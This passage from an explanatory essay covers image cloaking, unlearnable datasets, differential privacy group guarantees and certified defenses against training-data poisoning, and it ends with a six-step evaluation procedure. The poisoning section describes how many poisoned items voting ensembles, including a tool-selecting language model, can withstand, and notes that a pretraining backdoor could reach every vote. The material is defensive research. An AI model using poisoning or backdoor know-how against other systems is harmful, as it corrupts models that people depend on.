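A full-coverage test doesn't measure how hard it is to find unprotected images instead. This takes almost no effort for someone who just wants pictures of cats, but it may be hard for someone who wants a living painter's latest work. Removing the protection can also take little time per image. In one test, BridgePure's training time came to about two seconds for each of the 40,000 images it cleaned.

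Researchers can reasonably claim that a method deters adversaries if they report how many hours or how much money an adversary must spend to get around it. Whether it works in a deployment depends on the adversary. A company that scrapes billions of pictures probably won't look for an untreated photo of one person, but a stalker might. Using a defense can also put the protector at risk. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police could target people whose photos show signs of cloaking.

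### The case against it

Critics can reply that the adversary chooses which copy to use. If one untreated copy is enough, the average protection of all the copies matters little. Suppose there are u untreated copies and the adversary finds each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^u

With 20 copies and a 5% chance of finding each, this is 64%.

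The argument is strong for face matching and for models whose original weights are public. It is weaker for unlearnable datasets, where an adversary usually needs many clean images, and it hardly applies to a watermark that a detector has found. A claim about a deployment should therefore be backed by a test with one leaked copy whenever one copy could be enough.

Protectors also can't recall copies that others already have, so an alteration has to work against later models too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues illustrated this with ordinary object recognition, altering images to fool four of the best networks of 2015. The alterations also fooled other networks from that period but had almost no effect on later ones. People who change their appearance in front of a camera have an easier task, because the recognition system is already in place and they can adapt to it.

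A claim about a method should therefore name the models tested and the date. A claim about a deployment should also state the date coverage began, so that users know which older photos it leaves out. These limits matter less when the protector can keep updating the defense, as with an output filter on a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers.

The last objection is that users act on the headline protection rate, for example by posting photos they would otherwise have kept offline. This is plausible, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who raised the worry, tested recognition models, not user behavior. The problem is also partly the wording, because users who see an unqualified rate may assume it applies to them. Adding "for people whose online photos are all cloaked" would make its limits clear.

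### Privacy over several copies

Some defenses come with a guarantee that specifies how protection weakens as the number of copies grows. With differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and the bound of ε becomes kε for k records, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states. To see why, take a series of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_k, each of which differs from the one before in a single record. Applying the limit at every step gives

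Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S]

Here M is again the training method and S any set of possible models.

Suppose an adversary initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a patient's data was used in training. If the patient's data appears in k records, evidence from the model multiplies the odds by at most e^(kε). The table shows the limits for different values of k when ε = 1.

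| Records with her data | Largest factor by which the odds can change | Highest probability the adversary can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 96% |

These are limits, and a real attack may fall well short of them. But with ten copies, the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty. To keep the combined limit at 2.7, the company would have to set ε to 0.1 for each record. Protecting K records from one person takes K times as much noise for simple sums and counts, according to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026).

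The meaning of ε therefore depends on the unit of privacy, which is the data the guarantee treats as a single item. It can be a row in a table, as in NIST's *event-level privacy* definition, or everything one person contributed. The second choice covers a patient whose hospital added ten records under her name. It doesn't fully cover a party photo that four guests each upload, because data contributed by several users gets only the weaker group guarantee, as *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) explains.

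Some versions of differential privacy give up protection for groups altogether. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) does this to make results more accurate, on the grounds that differential privacy was always meant to protect individuals. A user who sees only the term "differential privacy" can't tell whether duplicates are covered.

Google has published a language model with a guarantee of this kind. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, a stretch of training text. The extra term δ allows for a very small chance that the main limit fails. Over k sequences it grows to

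δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With Google's figures, this probability limit exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, so the published numbers alone give no guarantee for a passage that appears in 13 sequences. The model may still protect the passage, because general conversions like this one tend to be loose, according to *Tight End-to-End Accounting*. That paper instead analyzes each algorithm directly and calculates the guarantee for several group sizes, which is much like a coverage curve for privacy.

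The privacy guarantee also makes the model less capable. According to The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI*, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models released five years earlier.

### Votes that tolerate poisoned items

A developer who trains on data from strangers can also get a guarantee that covers a stated number of poisoned items. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. Each item's group depends only on its content, such as the sum of the pixel values for an image. Adding or removing one item therefore affects only one model and can change only one vote.

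If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is certain to survive any number of additions and removals up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten models classify a picture, with seven votes for "cat", two for "dog" and one for "horse". The formula gives 2. An adversary who adds two poisoned images can turn at most two cat votes into dog votes, and cat still wins five to four. A third poisoned image could change the answer. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

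The next table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The number of changes is the largest for which at least half of the test images are certain to be classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 additions or removals | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 additions or removals | 55.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 additions or removals | 95.9% |
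| CIFAR-10, only labels can be false | 1,000 | 392 false labels | 89.0% |

More models allow a larger lead in the vote, but each one has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowered both accuracy and tolerance. Even the better result covers only 9 changes in a dataset of 50,000 images. If an adversary planted 1,000 poisoned images, a filter would have to catch 99.1% of them to stay within that limit.

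A later method, *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), adds a second round in which every model votes for one of the two leading answers, so models that first voted for other answers still affect the result. With 50 groups of CIFAR-10 images and 32 models per group, it guaranteed the right answer for 61.5% of test images after 10 changes and 47.6% after 20. An earlier method that reuses each item in several models, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), guaranteed it for 50.3% and 19.9%.

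Splitting the data into more groups may not always help. The basic guarantee assumes that one poisoned item can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 test, an ensemble of 10 models withstood a median of 219 false labels, while an ensemble of 1,000 withstood 173. These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they don't cover poisoned images.

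Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to a language model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For the median request, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, because the 500 models ran one at a time. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but need far more hardware.

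This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote. Splitting the pretraining data would avoid this, but each group would need enough text to train a competent language model.

Training many models isn't necessarily slow. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train on 1.28 million small images, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network, although classifying new images took several times as long. The amount of data is a more basic limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean items to learn, no method trained on N items can tolerate many more than N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, voting would be close to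 the best possible defense. With 50,000 images and a task that takes 1,000 to learn, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisoned images.

Near-duplicates use up this tolerance, as they do with differential privacy. An adversary who adds ten slightly different versions of one poisoned image makes ten changes, and each may fall in a different group.

### A test procedure

People who evaluate differential privacy have official guidance on what a claim should include. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, explained in a draft that a guarantee depends on both ε and the unit of privacy, and that evaluators must also examine security, access to the data and how it was collected. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. Cloaks and unlearnable datasets seem to have no equivalent. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues encourage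 researchers to write a formal game specifying who acts when and what each party knows, but doing so doesn't by itself require a test at partial coverage.

A fuller test would have six steps:

1. Name everyone who may have untreated copies or similar material, including archives, former customers and the protector's own staff.
2. Measure protection at several levels of coverage, including a test with one leaked copy. Let the adversary choose that copy, since a random one may be blurred. For larger leaks, also try leaving out everything from one source, because real misses tend to cluster.
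3. Report the marginal contribution of the treated items separately, by training another model on the untreated items alone.
4. Give the adversary matched pairs if it could make them with a public tool, and earlier versions of the data or model if anyone could have saved them.
5. Search for near-duplicates, count them as untreated copies, and calculate the actual coverage.
6. State the coverage at which the claim fails, using a definition of failure chosen before the test.

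Suppose an archive treats its 50,000 bird photos with a publicly available program and claims that nobody can use them to train a good bird classifier. A network trained on untreated photos reaches 90% accuracy. The testers decide in advance that the claim fails if the adversary gets above 50%. The results in the table are invented.

| Step | Result for the bird archive |
|---|---|
| Who may have untreated copies | The photographers, 300 former subscribers and a web archive |
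| Accuracy at each level of coverage | 6% at full coverage, 6% with one leaked photo, 38% at 99% coverage, 55% at 96%, 72% at 90% |
| Marginal contribution at 96% coverage | 3 points, since the 2,000 clean photos alone give 52% |
| Matched pairs | 88% after the adversary makes pairs from 500 leaked photos and cleans the rest |
| Near-duplicates | 2,000 similar shots on the photographers' own websites, so actual coverage is about 96% |
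| Where the claim fails | Between 99% and 96% coverage without pairs, and at 99% or higher with them |

The archive can still claim that its treated photos add little for an adversary who trains on everything, but not that nobody can train a good classifier, because the photographers' websites already provide enough clean pictures to reach 55%. Persuading the photographers to take those pictures down would help only against people who haven't saved them. Withdrawing the public program would make new pairs harder to get, but anyone with a copy could keep making them.
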